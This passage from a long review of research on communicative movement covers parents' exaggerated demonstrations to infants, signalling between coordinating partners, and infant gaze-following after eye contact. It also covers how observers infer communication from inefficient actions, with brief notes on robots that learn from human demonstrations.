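| Length of demonstration (seconds) | 13.3 / 6.6 | 9.5 / 5.1 | 8.5 / 4.6 |
| Share of the time spent pausing | 20% / 7% | 18% / 7% | 16% / 4% |
| Speed while moving (pixels per second) | 149 / 231 | 170 / 230 | 163 / 248 |
| Path length ÷ straight-line distance | 2.98 / 2.19 | 2.61 / 1.98 | 1.75 / 1.64 |

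Rohlfing and colleagues conclude that pauses and slower movement help children of all these ages by dividing an action into parts, while longer demonstrations and wider, more angular movements mainly hold the attention of the youngest. The first conclusion looks sound. The second is less secure, because parents of the youngest children also took longest when showing the action to an adult, and in every age group the demonstration for the child lasted about twice as long as the one for the adult. Angular movement is the only feature for which Rohlfing and colleagues report that the difference between demonstrations for children and adults depended on the child's age.

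Pauses also let the parent check whether the child is following. Rohlfing and colleagues cite earlier work by Pitsch and others, in which 39% of infants aged 8 to 11 months looked ahead to where an object was going. Parents tended to treat such a look as a sign of understanding if it came during a pause. If it came in the middle of a movement, they tended to treat it as a sign of inattention and changed the range of their movement. So unlike the teachers in most of the models, parents don't plan the whole demonstration in advance.

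Roboticists have been interested in motionese because a robot watching a demonstration also has to find the parts that matter. Rohlfing and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Nagai and Rohlfing among work that uses these changes to simplify an artificial system's input and highlight what is relevant. Their own measuring program marks a pause wherever the hand stays below 25 pixels per second for more than three video frames. A robot with the same rule could cut a demonstration into steps without recognizing the objects in it, and the long pauses parents make for children would give it clearer places to cut. But it would also cut wherever a parent had stopped to get the baby's attention back, so it might mark steps that aren't there.

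### What infants gain

Brand and Shallcross found that infants of 6 to 8 months and of 11 to 13 months looked longer at motionese than at demonstrations meant for adults. Koterba and Iverson told parents of 8- to 10-month-olds to use large or small movements, with or without repetition. Infants looked longer when the movements were large, repeated or both. Williamson and Brand found that two-year-olds were more likely to copy an action after seeing motionese than after seeing an adult-style demonstration. But the demonstrator also sat closer and showed more emotion when using motionese, so the size of the movements may not have caused the difference.

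*How infant‐directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration* (Meyer, van Schaik and colleagues, 2022) separated the effect of large movements from the effect of varied ones. Infants of 15 months watched an animated figure stack rings, build a tower of cups and drop balls into a bucket, using five movements for each task. In one task the figure lifted every object to a normal height, in another it lifted them all high, and in the third it mixed the two heights. The researchers recorded the infants' theta waves, a slow brain rhythm that gets stronger at the front of the head when infants pay attention. The rhythm was stronger when the figure mixed the heights than when it kept to either one.

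Mixed movements are more complex and more surprising than uniform ones. In a computer model, the best predictor of the infants' theta waves was surprise, meaning how improbable each movement was given the ones before it. Infants who responded more strongly to the mixed movements were also more likely to perform the actions themselves afterwards. This is a correlation between infants, and attentive infants may both respond more strongly and learn better. The sample was also small, with usable data from only 23 of the 47 infants tested.

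Parents seem to vary their movements in this way without instruction. In a study by Fukuyama and others, mothers of 11- to 13-month-olds demonstrated how to nest cups. They varied their movements more after the child did something irrelevant with the cups, and less after the child nested them correctly.

It is harder to show that natural motionese improves learning. In van Schaik and colleagues' experiment, infants could try the toys between demonstrations. The size and speed of the parent's movements did not differ between demonstrations before an infant's success and those before a failure. Distance did differ, but unexpectedly, parents demonstrated closer to the infant before failures. On a table 78 centimetres wide, the parent's finger was on average 54 centimetres towards the infant before failures and 49 before successes.

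Parents demonstrated closer to infants than to adults, which leads van Schaik and colleagues to suggest that there is a "just right" distance. A large movement very close to an infant's face may leave the infant's field of view. Alternatively, parents may lean in when the infant isn't following, in which case the failure would cause the closeness. The direction of cause is also unclear for repetition. Parents demonstrated the twisting toy about four times, presumably because they could see it was hard, and infants succeeded with it in only 10% of attempts.

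Longer looking doesn't always change what infants do. In *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* (Rutkowska, Mermier and colleagues, 2025), infants watched actors move one toy in a way that expressed positive emotion and another in a way that expressed negative emotion. The emotion expressed affected which toy the infants looked at but not which one they handled. Parents also usually talk as they demonstrate. *Infant-directed speech facilitates action learning* (2020) reports that mothers' speech predicted how well infants learned an action, even after accounting for how the mothers moved.

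### A theory of signalling between partners

Partners who already know how to do a task still need to anticipate each other's actions. They can help each other do this through sensorimotor communication, which means altering a practical movement so that it also signals what they are about to do. For example, a volleyball player can exaggerate the start of a pass so that her teammate sees sooner which way the ball is going. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, propose that people do this when the benefit to the joint task outweighs the extra effort.

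In one theory, each action corresponds to a range of possible movements, some more probable than others. To signal which action she has chosen, the actor starts with the usual probabilities for that action and lowers the probability of a movement more the more typical it is of an alternative action.

Suppose two people must grasp a bottle together, and only one of them knows whether to grasp it at the top or the bottom. Suppose also that halfway through an ordinary reach, her hand is at middle height 70% of the time, whichever target she is reaching for. The other 30% of the time, it is high if she is reaching for the top and low if she is reaching for the bottom. Her partner learns nothing about the target from a hand at middle height but can identify it from a high or low one. The theory includes a weight that sets how strongly she avoids ambiguous movements.

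| Weight on signalling | Hand at middle height | Hand high | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary reach) | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 46% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.20 |

The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. With a weight of 0.5, the partner knows the target halfway through the reach 46% of the time instead of 30%, and the cost is small. A weight of 1 makes him certain, but the cost is about twenty times as high. The actor estimates how likely her partner is to recognise the action at each weight and balances this against the cost. If he already knows the target, she gains nothing by signalling and should reach normally.

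The actor in this theory stops exaggerating when further clarity isn't worth the effort, whereas the robot planner needed a cap on exaggeration. Her signal also depends on which alternatives she considers. In simulations with targets to the left, in the centre and to the right, an actor reaching left had to bend her path further, and for longer, to rule out the centre target than the right-hand one. If she considered only the right-hand target, she would stop signalling too early to rule out the centre.

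### When only one partner knows the target

The bottle comes from an experiment by Sacheli and others in 2013. The leader knew where to grasp it, and the follower had to grasp it at the same place and time. Leaders raised their arm higher than usual when reaching for the top and kept it lower than usual when reaching for the bottom. Pezzulo and colleagues fitted their theory to the recorded movements. A model without signalling fitted worst, and the best model let the amount of signalling change during the reach. However, they chose the weights to match the recordings, so the fit shows that the theory can describe the movements, but it doesn't yet predict how much a leader will signal.

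*The body talks*, a 2019 review by Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues, describes several other experiments that test whether signalling depends on what the partner needs. Candidi and others repeated the bottle task over many trials in which the targets secretly followed a pattern, such as up, down, up. Leaders usually stopped signalling once the follower seemed to have picked up the pattern. Leibfried and others found that people signalled less when it cost more and when the follower was less uncertain. In a task by Vesper and Richardson, partners had to press one of four buttons together, and only the leader knew which. Leaders lifted their hand higher on the way to the farther buttons, so the height of the movement indicated which button to press.

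People also adapt their movements to what their partner can perceive. Vesper and Sevdalis (2020), in *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, describe a study in which pairs had to reach their targets at the same moment. When they could see each other, they moved their hands higher, which improved their timing. When they could only hear each other arrive, they made their timing more regular. Expert pianists playing duets raised their fingers higher when they could hear less of each other.

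Not all the results fit the idea that people simply weigh the effort of signalling against its benefit. People sometimes go on signalling after their partner has stopped needing it, perhaps so that the signal still works later. They also don't signal in every joint task. When two people tap in time and each can hear the other, both adjust from tap to tap and stay together about as well as each would with a metronome. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that signalling matters most when this mutual adjustment isn't enough, especially when one partner knows something the other does not.

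Most of this research concerns a person's next movement, such as which button they are about to press. *Communicative modulations of early action components support the prediction of distal goals* (2024) extends it to later goals, which partners can predict better if the actor alters an early part of the action.

### Teaching compared with coordination

Studies of motionese and of signalling use different tasks and age groups, so their results are hard to compare. McEllin, Knoblich and Sebanz (2018), in *Distinct kinematic markers of demonstration and joint action coordination?*, compared the two directly by having adults play a sequence of notes on a virtual xylophone, either to teach it to a learner or in time with a partner. They made larger movements in both cases but slowed down only when playing with a partner.

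Slow movement doesn't always mean coordination, since parents also slow down when they teach infants. Communicative movements can also be faster than practical ones. *Signers and Speakers Show Distinct Temporal Kinematic Signatures* (2025) lists several studies in which they reached a higher top speed. A larger movement has to be faster if it takes the same time. Whether people speed up or slow down therefore seems to depend on the task and the learner.

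Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning*, propose that the variety of people's movements distinguishes teaching from coordination better than the size of those movements does. Partners who have to act together tend to make their movements more alike from one trial to the next, which makes them easier to predict. A parent who wants a baby's attention varies their movements more and becomes harder to predict. In this account, a signal to a partner is also surprising at first, because it departs from the usual movement, but becomes predictable once the leader has used it in the same way several times.

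The proposal fits Fukuyama's finding that mothers varied their movements less once the child had understood. But the evidence for teaching comes mainly from studies with infants, and the evidence for coordination mainly from studies with adults. Sacheli and colleagues point out that no study has directly examined whether adults alter their movements to coordinate with infants, for instance when feeding them or changing a nappy.

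### Signals and side effects

An observer can learn from a movement that wasn't meant as a message. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of a running gazelle, whose tracks help a lion even though the gazelle isn't trying to communicate. They think most studies of joint action don't separate communication from such side effects. In one study they describe, two people moved a linked device to a target faster together than either did alone, because one did the speeding up and the other the slowing down. Neither knew they were dividing the work, and each thought the other was getting in the way.

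The best evidence that a movement is a signal is that it changes with the partner's needs, as the leaders' movements did. A signal adjusted in this way counts as "intentional" here, even if the actor isn't aware of adjusting it. Newman-Norlund and others ran an experiment that varied only what the actors believed about their partner. Adults moved a token around a virtual board to show a partner a location, and changed their timing to mark it. They did so more strongly when they believed the partner was a child, although the partner was always an adult. The partner's behavior couldn't explain the difference, so it must have come from the actors' idea of what a child needs.

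The case is weaker for motionese. Being watched can't be the whole explanation, since the parents in both tracking studies also had an adult audience. But several of the measures could reflect one change, because a parent who simply moves more slowly will take longer and may spend more time below the speed that counts as a pause. Holding attention is also different from informing. A partner can infer from a leader's high wrist that the leader is reaching for the top of the bottle rather than the bottom, but a baby learns nothing about a peg from a high arc on the way to it. Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that the arc holds attention because it is unexpected.

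Monkeys make some of the same changes. *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* reports on long-tailed macaques that clean their teeth with strands of hair. When their infant was near, mothers paused more often, repeated the action more and cleaned for longer in each bout. They may have been teaching, but a mother who stops to check on her infant would also pause more and have to start again.

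## Eye contact, speech and other signs that teaching has begun

The literal and pragmatic observers in the park watched the same walk along the pavement but drew different conclusions about the grass, because they had made different assumptions about whether the walker was trying to show them anything. Neither could check his assumption from the walk alone. If the walker had looked an observer in the eye and said "watch me" before setting off, he would have known that she was trying to show him something. Psychologists call such signals ostensive cues. They include eye contact and calling someone's name, and they indicate that what follows is addressed to the observer.

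### The intention to inform and the intention to be recognised

Forgács (2024), in *Meaning as mentalization*, traces the standard analysis to the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1957 separated the sense in which clouds mean rain from the sense in which a person means something by what she does. In the second sense, she wants to affect her audience and also wants them to recognise that she wants this. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed the idea in their 1986 book *Relevance*. In their terms, a person with an informative intention wants her audience to learn something, and a person with a communicative intention also wants them to recognise the informative intention.

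Suppose a woman wants her husband to know that the milk has run out. If she leaves the empty carton on the counter for him to find, she has an informative intention but does not reveal it. He will probably realise that they need milk, just as he would if she had forgotten to throw the carton away. If she catches his eye and holds up the carton, she also has a communicative intention. He can now ask why she is showing it to him, and may work out that she wants him to go to the shop. Legible motion is often like the carton on the counter, since people can benefit from a robot's exaggerated reach without noticing that it is for them.

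Forgács describes communication as starting when the audience recognises the communicative intention and succeeding when they also recognise the informative one. Believing the message is a further step. An audience can recognise the communicative intention without the informative one, as when a man hears a stranger calling to him in a language he doesn't speak. He knows that she is addressing him but not what she wants. Csibra, in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, proposes that babies are often in this position, recognising from certain signals that someone is addressing them before they can work out what the person means.

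### Natural pedagogy

Gergely Csibra and György Gergely made this proposal part of natural pedagogy, a theory they set out in 2009. They argue that human babies are born ready to be taught. Forgács lists three cues that may work from about four or five months of age. The first is eye contact, and the second is infant-directed speech, which is slower than ordinary speech and has a higher and more varied pitch. The third is a response timed to what the baby does, such as a parent's answer to each babble. This third cue doesn't require a face. Frith (2008), in *Social cognition*, reports that infants will treat an inanimate object as able to communicate if it responds to them or to another person.

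According to the theory, a baby who notices such a cue expects to learn something from what the adult does next. The baby also assumes that the lesson holds generally and that other people know it too. If a woman greets a baby and then shakes a rattle, the baby should conclude that rattles of this kind make a noise. A baby who just happened to see her shake it would have less reason to think that other rattles make a noise too.

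This assumption makes learning fast but can lead the baby to false conclusions. Frith describes evidence that 14-month-olds treat a person's fear or pleasure as information about the object and not about the person. An infant who saw someone with a phobia of birds look frightened of one would presumably conclude that the bird was dangerous. By 18 months, infants recognise that people can have different attitudes to the same thing.

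Many psychologists would agree that babies like eye contact and pay attention to it. Csibra and Gergely make the stronger claim that cues like this have an effect that other attention-getting events don't. Most experiments on this question have measured whether a baby looks where an adult is looking.

### Following an adult's gaze

Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, tested 40 six-month-olds in four groups of ten. Each baby watched six short films of a woman sitting behind a table with a toy on either side of her. She looked down at the start and turned to look at one of the toys at the end. In between, one group saw her look into the camera and raise her eyebrows for two seconds, while a second group saw a moving cartoon cover her head for that time.

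An eye tracker recorded which toy the baby looked at first after the woman began to turn. Senju and Csibra then gave each baby a score:

score = (first looks at the woman's toy − first looks at the other toy) ÷ all first looks

A baby who looked first at the toy the woman turned towards in four films out of six would score 0.33, and random looking would average zero. Babies who had seen the woman make eye contact scored well above zero, while those who had seen the cartoon did not. Both groups watched her head for about the same time before she turned, 1.6 and 1.5 seconds per film, so the cartoon held their attention about as well as eye contact did.

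The other two groups saw the cartoon film with a voice saying "hello". Babies followed the woman's gaze when the greeting was in infant-directed speech, but not when the same speaker said it flatly, as if to an adult. This comparison is cleaner because both groups saw the same pictures. But the groups were very small, and another 21 babies dropped out, mostly because they were inattentive.

Hernik and Broesch (2019), in *Infant gaze following depends on communicative signals*, repeated the comparison of infant-directed and adult-directed greetings on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, where parents have less face-to-face contact with babies than in the West. They showed 22 babies aged five to seven months films of local women who gave a greeting in the local language and then looked at one of two toys. The babies looked longer and more often at that toy than at the other one after the infant-directed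 greeting, but not after the adult-directed greeting.

The replication was only partial. The babies' first look, the main measure in 2008, was at chance after both greetings. When Hernik and Broesch compared the two greetings directly, the differences were significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value. On the usual two-tailed test, the p-values would have been 0.06 for looking time and 0.09 for the number of looks, both above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

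### A shiver instead of eye contact

Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, thought the 2008 experiment lacked an important control, because the cartoon might have drawn attention away from the woman or confused the babies when it vanished. The researchers therefore had actors do something eye-catching but not communicative. Twenty-two six-month-olds saw films in which a woman turned to a toy after looking at them, shivering while looking down, nodding, nodding while looking at them, or doing nothing.

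The babies followed the woman's gaze after eye contact and after the shiver, but not when she had done nothing. The results for nodding were borderline. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that babies follow the gaze of anyone whose behaviour has caught their attention, whether or not that person is addressing them.

Senju and Csibra replied with three others that July. The journal later removed their comment from its website, and a blog republished it as *For the record*, by Csibra, Hernik and colleagues. The five researchers pointed out that the wrong formula had more than doubled the apparent size of the effects. The right formula reduces the effect of eye contact from 0.94 to 0.46 and the effect of the shiver from 0.89 to 0.44. They also noted that the one-tailed tests, which Hernik later used in Vanuatu too, set a lower bar for significance than almost all comparable studies had, though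 they did not necessarily object to such tests. On two-tailed tests, only eye contact would be significant, with a p-value of 0.044 compared with 0.054 for the shiver. But the two effects are almost the same size, so this difference in significance is poor evidence that eye contact does something a shiver cannot.

Their other objections are stronger. Babies looked at the woman's head for at least a quarter of a second less when she did nothing, so they may have missed her turning. Every baby saw all five kinds of film, with the same five women, so a baby who followed the gaze of a shivering woman might have seen her make eye contact a few minutes earlier. Unless researchers measure attention independently, explaining the result by attention only restates the fact that babies followed the woman's gaze. The idea that the vanishing cartoon confused babies is harder to support, because the cartoon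 vanished in the same way when they heard the infant-directed greeting, and they followed the woman's gaze then.

### Later replications

Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020), in *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, describe two later experiments that compared eye contact, shivering and no cue. Gredebäck and others (2018) showed different films to different babies, which dealt with the objection about seeing the same woman earlier. The 94 six-month-olds they tested followed the woman's gaze about equally in all three conditions. Ishikawa and Itakura tested ten-month-olds, who followed her gaze above chance only after eye contact. The table compares the five studies.

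| Study | Age of babies | Followed gaze after | Did not clearly follow gaze after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senju and Csibra | 6 months | Eye contact, infant-directed greeting | Cartoon, adult-directed greeting |
| Szufnarowska and colleagues | 6 months | Eye contact, shiver | No cue |
| Gredebäck and others, 2018 | 6 months | Eye contact, shiver, no cue | |
| Hernik and Broesch | 5–7 months | Infant-directed greeting (not on first look) | Adult-directed greeting |
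| Ishikawa and Itakura | 10 months | Eye contact | Shiver, no cue |

Babies followed the woman's gaze after eye contact in all four studies that used it. The studies disagree about what babies do without such a cue, and natural pedagogy predicts that young babies won't follow. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Is ostension any more than attention?*, lists the 2018 experiment as a successful replication of Szufnarowska and colleagues. The experiment reproduced their result for the shiver but contradicted their result for no cue, and the attention explanation depends on both. The babies in 2018 looked at the woman longest when she shivered, yet they were no more likely to follow her gaze.

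Another possibility is that eye contact excites babies. In the study of ten-month-olds, eye contact raised the babies' heart rates, although they looked at the woman's face for about the same time in every condition. The higher a baby's heart rate before the woman turned, the more likely the baby was to follow her gaze, with or without a communicative cue. But heart rate accounted for only part of the effect of eye contact, and researchers don't know why it rose.

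### Could babies learn what the cues mean?

Babies might also learn to follow gaze because it pays off. When a parent turns to look at something, there is often something interesting there. Ishikawa and colleagues simulated a baby who learns in this way. At each trial the simulated baby either follows an adult's gaze or looks at one of two objects at random, then updates the value of that choice:

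new value = old value + 0.005 × alertness × (reward × chance of reward × strength of cue − old value)

The simulated baby is assumed to enjoy looking at the same thing as someone else, so following the adult's gaze always brings a reward, while looking at random brings a reward half the time. A strong communicative cue makes the reward seem larger and, in the version the researchers prefer, also makes the baby more alert. The value of following gaze settled after about 1,750 trials, and from then on the baby followed the adult's gaze about 75% of the time, with or without a cue.

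Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that the experiments may conflict because cues help babies learn to follow gaze, but experienced babies don't need them. However, three of the conflicting experiments tested babies of the same age, and the ten-month-olds, who should have needed the cue least, followed gaze only when given it. The simulation also can't show that cues help learning, because the researchers built that assumption into it.

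*Infant Gaze Following Is Stable Across Markedly Different Cultures* (Gredebäck, Astor and colleagues, 2025) tested 809 nine-month-olds in Sweden, Bhutan, Zimbabwe and a refugee camp in Uganda. The babies watched films of an adult who looked into the camera and then at a toy. When they looked from the adult's face to a toy, they chose the one the adult was looking at 62% of the time. The rate was similar in every country, whether or not the babies' mothers were depressed or had lived through war. Such strain might be expected to affect parenting, so the result makes it less likely that babies need a particular style of parenting to learn to follow gaze, though all of them may have had enough experience by nine months. The study can't show whether babies need ostensive cues, because the adults always looked into the camera first.

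### What babies learn after someone addresses them

A baby may look where an adult looks without concluding anything about whether the adult is teaching, so the gaze experiments test only part of natural pedagogy. Evidence about what babies then learn is more relevant to the rest of the theory, but there is less of it here.

Frith describes an experiment in which an adult turned on a light by touching a box with her head. Infants readily copied her if she had made eye contact first, but hardly any did otherwise. An observer who thought she only wanted the light on could press the box by hand. One who thought she was teaching would have reason to copy her method, since she had used her head when a hand would do. The result fits the theory well, but Frith gives no numbers, and his source is a 2004 conference paper by Király, Csibra and Gergely, two of whom proposed the theory.

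Being addressed may also help babies learn from unfamiliar cues. Wu, Tummeltshammer and colleagues (2014), in *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy*, showed eight-month-olds two identical cartoon animals in opposite corners of a screen while a sound played and a red square flashed around one of them. Earlier work had found that babies this age look at whatever the square surrounds but don't remember which sound went with it.

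In the first experiment, a woman's face appeared before each pair of animals and said "Hi baby, look at this!" but gave no hint about which corner to watch. The researchers then stopped showing the face and introduced new animals with new sounds. In the test, they played each sound over four empty frames and measured where the babies looked. The babies spent 47% of the time looking at the corner where the square had marked the matching animal, while chance would give 25%. Babies who had never seen the face spent 26% of the time looking there.

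A third group had watched two puppets talk to each other instead, and spent 37% of the time on the correct corner. They spent another 28% on the corner that the square had marked for the other sound, compared with 16% for babies who had seen the face. They seem to have remembered where the square flashed better than which sound went with it. The puppets helped somewhat, so some of the face's benefit may have come from seeing a social scene.

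### A robot that pauses when someone looks at it

A robot that learns from people also needs to detect when a lesson has begun. Mahzoon, Yoshikawa and Ishiguro (2019), in *Ostensive-Cue Sensitive Learning and Exclusive Evaluation of Policies*, took their solution from natural pedagogy. They reasoned that if adults make eye contact before teaching babies, those adults will probably do the same with a childlike robot.

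Their robot sat across a table from a person who moved a toy between three positions and tried to draw the robot's attention to it. At first the robot looked around at random and kept count of the results. For example, it compared how often it found the toy when both it and the person looked left with how often it found the toy when only one of them did. If both looking left predicted success much better than either alone, the robot adopted the rule of looking left whenever the person did, so it could learn to follow gaze without being programmed to.

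Mahzoon and colleagues then added a rule for eye contact. When the person looked at the robot, it stopped moving, stopped counting and watched. Once the person looked away, the robot counted twice whatever happened next, assuming it was part of a lesson. They tested the robot with 48 adults. Each spent about 40 minutes with one of four versions, two of which had the new rule.

| Result after 800 time steps | With the eye-contact rule | Without it |
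|---|---|---|
| Table positions to which the robot learned to follow gaze | 92% | 75% |
| Average steps needed to learn this | 282 | 518 |
| Positions for which it learned to look back at the person for praise | 59% | 22% |

The robot with the rule also predicted the results of its own actions better. Double counting could also have made it learn more false rules, such as that moving its arm makes the toy appear. When the eye-contact rule was the only change, it learned 3.3 false rules on average instead of 2.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the researchers added the pause and the double counting together, we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped.

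The robot uses eye contact to decide how much to learn from an event, but it is still a literal observer because it interprets the event as before. A pragmatic observer would also infer why the person looked to the left at that moment and what she wanted the robot to understand.

The experiment was also an easy test of whether eye contact identifies teaching, because the researchers had asked everyone to teach the robot where the toy was. At home, people would look at a robot for many other reasons. Someone who glanced at it to make sure it was out of her way would also make it stop, watch her and give double weight to whatever happened next.

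## Telling from the action itself that it is meant to communicate

People can address someone without eye contact or a greeting. Thom Scott-Phillips, writing in The Psychologist, gives the example of tilting a coffee cup to ask for more. The tilt has to show both what he wants and that he is asking for something, not just moving his cup. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) call the second task "signalling signalhood".

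Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, propose that observers recognise many communicative movements by elimination. An observer first looks for a practical goal, a change in the physical world that would explain the movement, and if it quickly becomes clear that no such goal fits, concludes that the person is communicating. Someone who holds up an open hand and moves it from side to side isn't reaching for anything or pushing anything away, so she is probably waving.

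### Adding up the practical explanations

The calculation starts out like a passive observer's:

probability of a practical goal, given the movement ∝ sum over all practical goals of (likelihood of the movement, given the goal × probability of the goal) × prior probability that she is acting practically

In symbols, this is p(W | a) ∝ Σ p(a | g) × p(g | W) × p(W), where a is the movement, g is one possible goal and W stands for acting on the physical world. The sum is small only if every goal on the list explains the movement badly.

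As with the unlisted shop, a passive observer loses this information when he divides by the total. Suppose the actor on the grid from earlier sections takes two steps right and two steps back, then repeats the trip. Each round trip wastes four steps whether she wants A or B, so a passive observer stays at even odds. But the total falls to e^−4, about 0.018, after the first trip and to e^−8, about 0.0003, after the second, so she is probably not on her way to either goal.

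The formula has no term for how likely a person would be to move this way if she were communicating. It therefore measures only how badly practical explanations fit the movement, and the observer still has to infer that she is communicating.

### Rare movements and inefficient ones

Royka and colleagues call a movement rare if people seldom make it while pursuing practical goals. A thumbs-up is rare in this sense, but many inefficient movements are not, because people often take a wrong turn, stop for something on the way or walk around an obstacle that the observer can't see. Repetition can make an ordinary movement rare. Someone who opens a drawer probably wants something from it, but that goal hardly explains opening and closing it three times.

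In their first study, 30 people watched 23 short films of a moving dot. The instructions described the dot as an anthropologist on an island, who was either carrying out tasks or communicating with a helicopter overhead. Viewers rated how likely she was to be communicating on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers approximated rarity from the length of the path:

rarity = 1 − (shortest distance from start to end ÷ distance travelled)

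A straight walk scores 0, a walk twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and a walk that returns to its start scores 1. The average ratings correlated with this score at 0.80, and at 0.87 when another 30 people repeated the study.

The score measures inefficiency, so the researchers also tried the fuller formula, which can count a zigzag towards a place as practical. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.77, no better than the simple score. People found paths that doubled back to their start more communicative than the formula predicted, and paths that wandered in one general direction less so. A walker who doubles back soon shows that she isn't going anywhere, while one who wanders in one direction looks practical for some time. This fits the idea that it matters how soon an observer can tell, which the formula left out because it used only the completed path. Without these two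 kinds of path the correlation rose to 0.90, but leaving out the worst-fitting cases would improve the fit of almost any model.

In the second study, the dot moved along a path one way, there and back once, or there and back twice, always covering the same total distance. Ratings rose by about 1.4 points with each repetition.

The third study tested whether people were responding to the shape of the path alone. Viewers saw the same paths either in open country or closely bordered by lakes, and the lakes gave the anthropologist a practical reason for every turn. The average rating was 4.64 without the lakes and 2.99 with them. In a replication, the averages were 4.92 and 3.06.

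To check whether viewers chose communication only because they couldn't think of another explanation, the researchers asked other people to explain the paths from the first study without mentioning communication, and to rate how hard this was. They report no significant relation between rarity and difficulty. The replication is less clear, with a correlation of 0.38 and a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.83. Rare paths may be somewhat harder to explain, but the relation looks much weaker than the one between rarity and communication.

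### Hand movements in three communities

The other four studies used films of a woman who stops stirring a bowl, makes a hand movement and goes back to stirring. Her eyes are never visible. Each movement was based on a practical action, such as wiping her hands. In the rare version she makes it where it could achieve nothing, in the repeated version she makes it three times, and in another she does both.

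In the fourth study, rarity raised the ratings by about 1.6 points and repetition by about 1 point. Separate groups rated how weird or how familiar the movements looked, and neither set of ratings showed the same pattern.

The researchers then compared the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, with people in the United States and, in one study, with people in San Borja, the nearest town. The table shows how often people gave the answer the theory predicts. Guessing would give about 50% in the first three rows. The last row excludes answers that described neither a practical goal nor a message.

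| Response | Tsimane' | San Borja | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the rare movement over the ordinary one as communicative | 56% | 61% | 84% |
| Chose the repeated movement over the ordinary one as communicative | 63% | 76% | 91% |
| Inferred from a rare, repeated movement that someone else was in the room | 79% | Not tested | 95% |
| Explained a rare, repeated movement as communication | 62% | Not tested | 81% |

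All three groups showed the same tendency, but the Tsimane' were only slightly above chance when choosing between two films. Royka and colleagues suggest that familiarity with experiments may explain the difference, and warn that the groups may have understood the task differently. The answers about whether another person was in the room are the most convincing evidence, because that question wasn't about communication.

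People may apply the same reasoning to objects. *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals* (Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) describes a hat that reserves a chair and a rope across an entrance, low enough to step over easily. Both U.S. and Tsimane' participants could work out what such objects meant without an existing convention.

### Choosing a movement that stands out

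If observers reason by elimination, a person who wants them to notice a signal should avoid movements with an obvious practical explanation. Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues, in *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*, tested this with a game in which people flew a spaceship by moving a robot arm over buttons. When aliens appeared, the player had to alert a partner who could see the arm but not the buttons. The partner was imaginary, so players couldn't learn from the partner's responses.

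For 78 players, the buttons filled only the top half of the screen, and 69% of their signals stayed entirely in the bottom half. For another 77, the buttons covered the whole screen, leaving no empty area to use, and these players signalled by repeating movements.

A small model shows why. Someone who is pressing buttons always moves straight to them. Someone who signals without thinking about the observer picks at random from four movements, one of which goes straight to the buttons. Suppose the observer initially thinks pressing and signalling are equally likely. After seeing the straight movement, he puts the chance of a signal at one in five, but after any of the other three he is certain it is a signal. A signaller who allows for this will choose the straight movement about 6% of the time instead of 25%.

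Once the observer knows that he is watching a message, he can also use an unexpected movement to infer which part of it matters. Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, studied 60 pairs playing a game on a four-by-four board. The sender had to move a token to her own goal and, on the way, show the receiver where his goal was. They could not talk, and they lost points for each extra step. The table gives the results for two separate groups of 29 and 31 pairs.

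| What the sender did | Share of messages | Receiver found his goal |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the receiver's goal and backed out | 64% and 55% | 87% and 88% |
| Went back and forth between his goal and the next square | 21% and 27% | 63% and 76% |
| Passed through his goal without turning back | 15% and 18% | 42% and 29% |

Senders used the two less successful methods more often when the receiver's goal lay on the sender's direct route, and a goal in that position was harder to point out by any method. So the methods alone don't explain the differences in success.

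Buidze and colleagues explain the senders' choices with a model based on surprise:

surprise of a move = −log₂(probability of the move)

The model assumes that people expect a token to keep going forward, to turn less often and to reverse least of all. With the values fitted to the first group, the probabilities are 0.61 for going forward (0.7 bits of surprise), 0.14 for each turn (2.8 bits) and 0.10 for reversing (3.3 bits), before adjusting for where the sender is heading. In the model, the sender favours surprising moves until the token reaches the receiver's goal, and then takes the shortest route to their own goal. The model fit about four in five senders better than either of two simpler versions.

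Receivers' pupils widened more, and their brain activity over the front and centre of the head rose more, at steps the model rated as more surprising. This suggests that receivers notice these steps, but not that they find the goal by noticing them.

### When a recognisable goal helps

In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that pantomime does not fit the theory's prediction that a movement will look more communicative the less sense it makes as a practical action. They filmed an actress making 30 movements in three settings. When she mimed drinking from a mug, for example, the mug was in her hand, on the table within reach but untouched, or missing. Thirty students rated "how communicative" each clip was from 1 to 7.

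The average rating was 5.29 with the object on the table, 4.23 with it in her hand and 3.87 with it missing. Viewers identified the action 85% of the time when the object was on the table, 98% when it was in her hand and 42% when it was missing. Gong and colleagues conclude that a pantomime looks most communicative when viewers can recognise the practical goal and also see that the actor isn't pursuing it.

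The question may explain part of the disagreement, since it left viewers to decide what "communicative" meant. Some may have rated how well the clip got an idea across, which would favour clips they understood. Even so, the result shows a gap in the theory. Reaching for nothing may show that a person is communicating, but the observer also has to work out what she means, so someone miming a drink has to stay close to real drinking.

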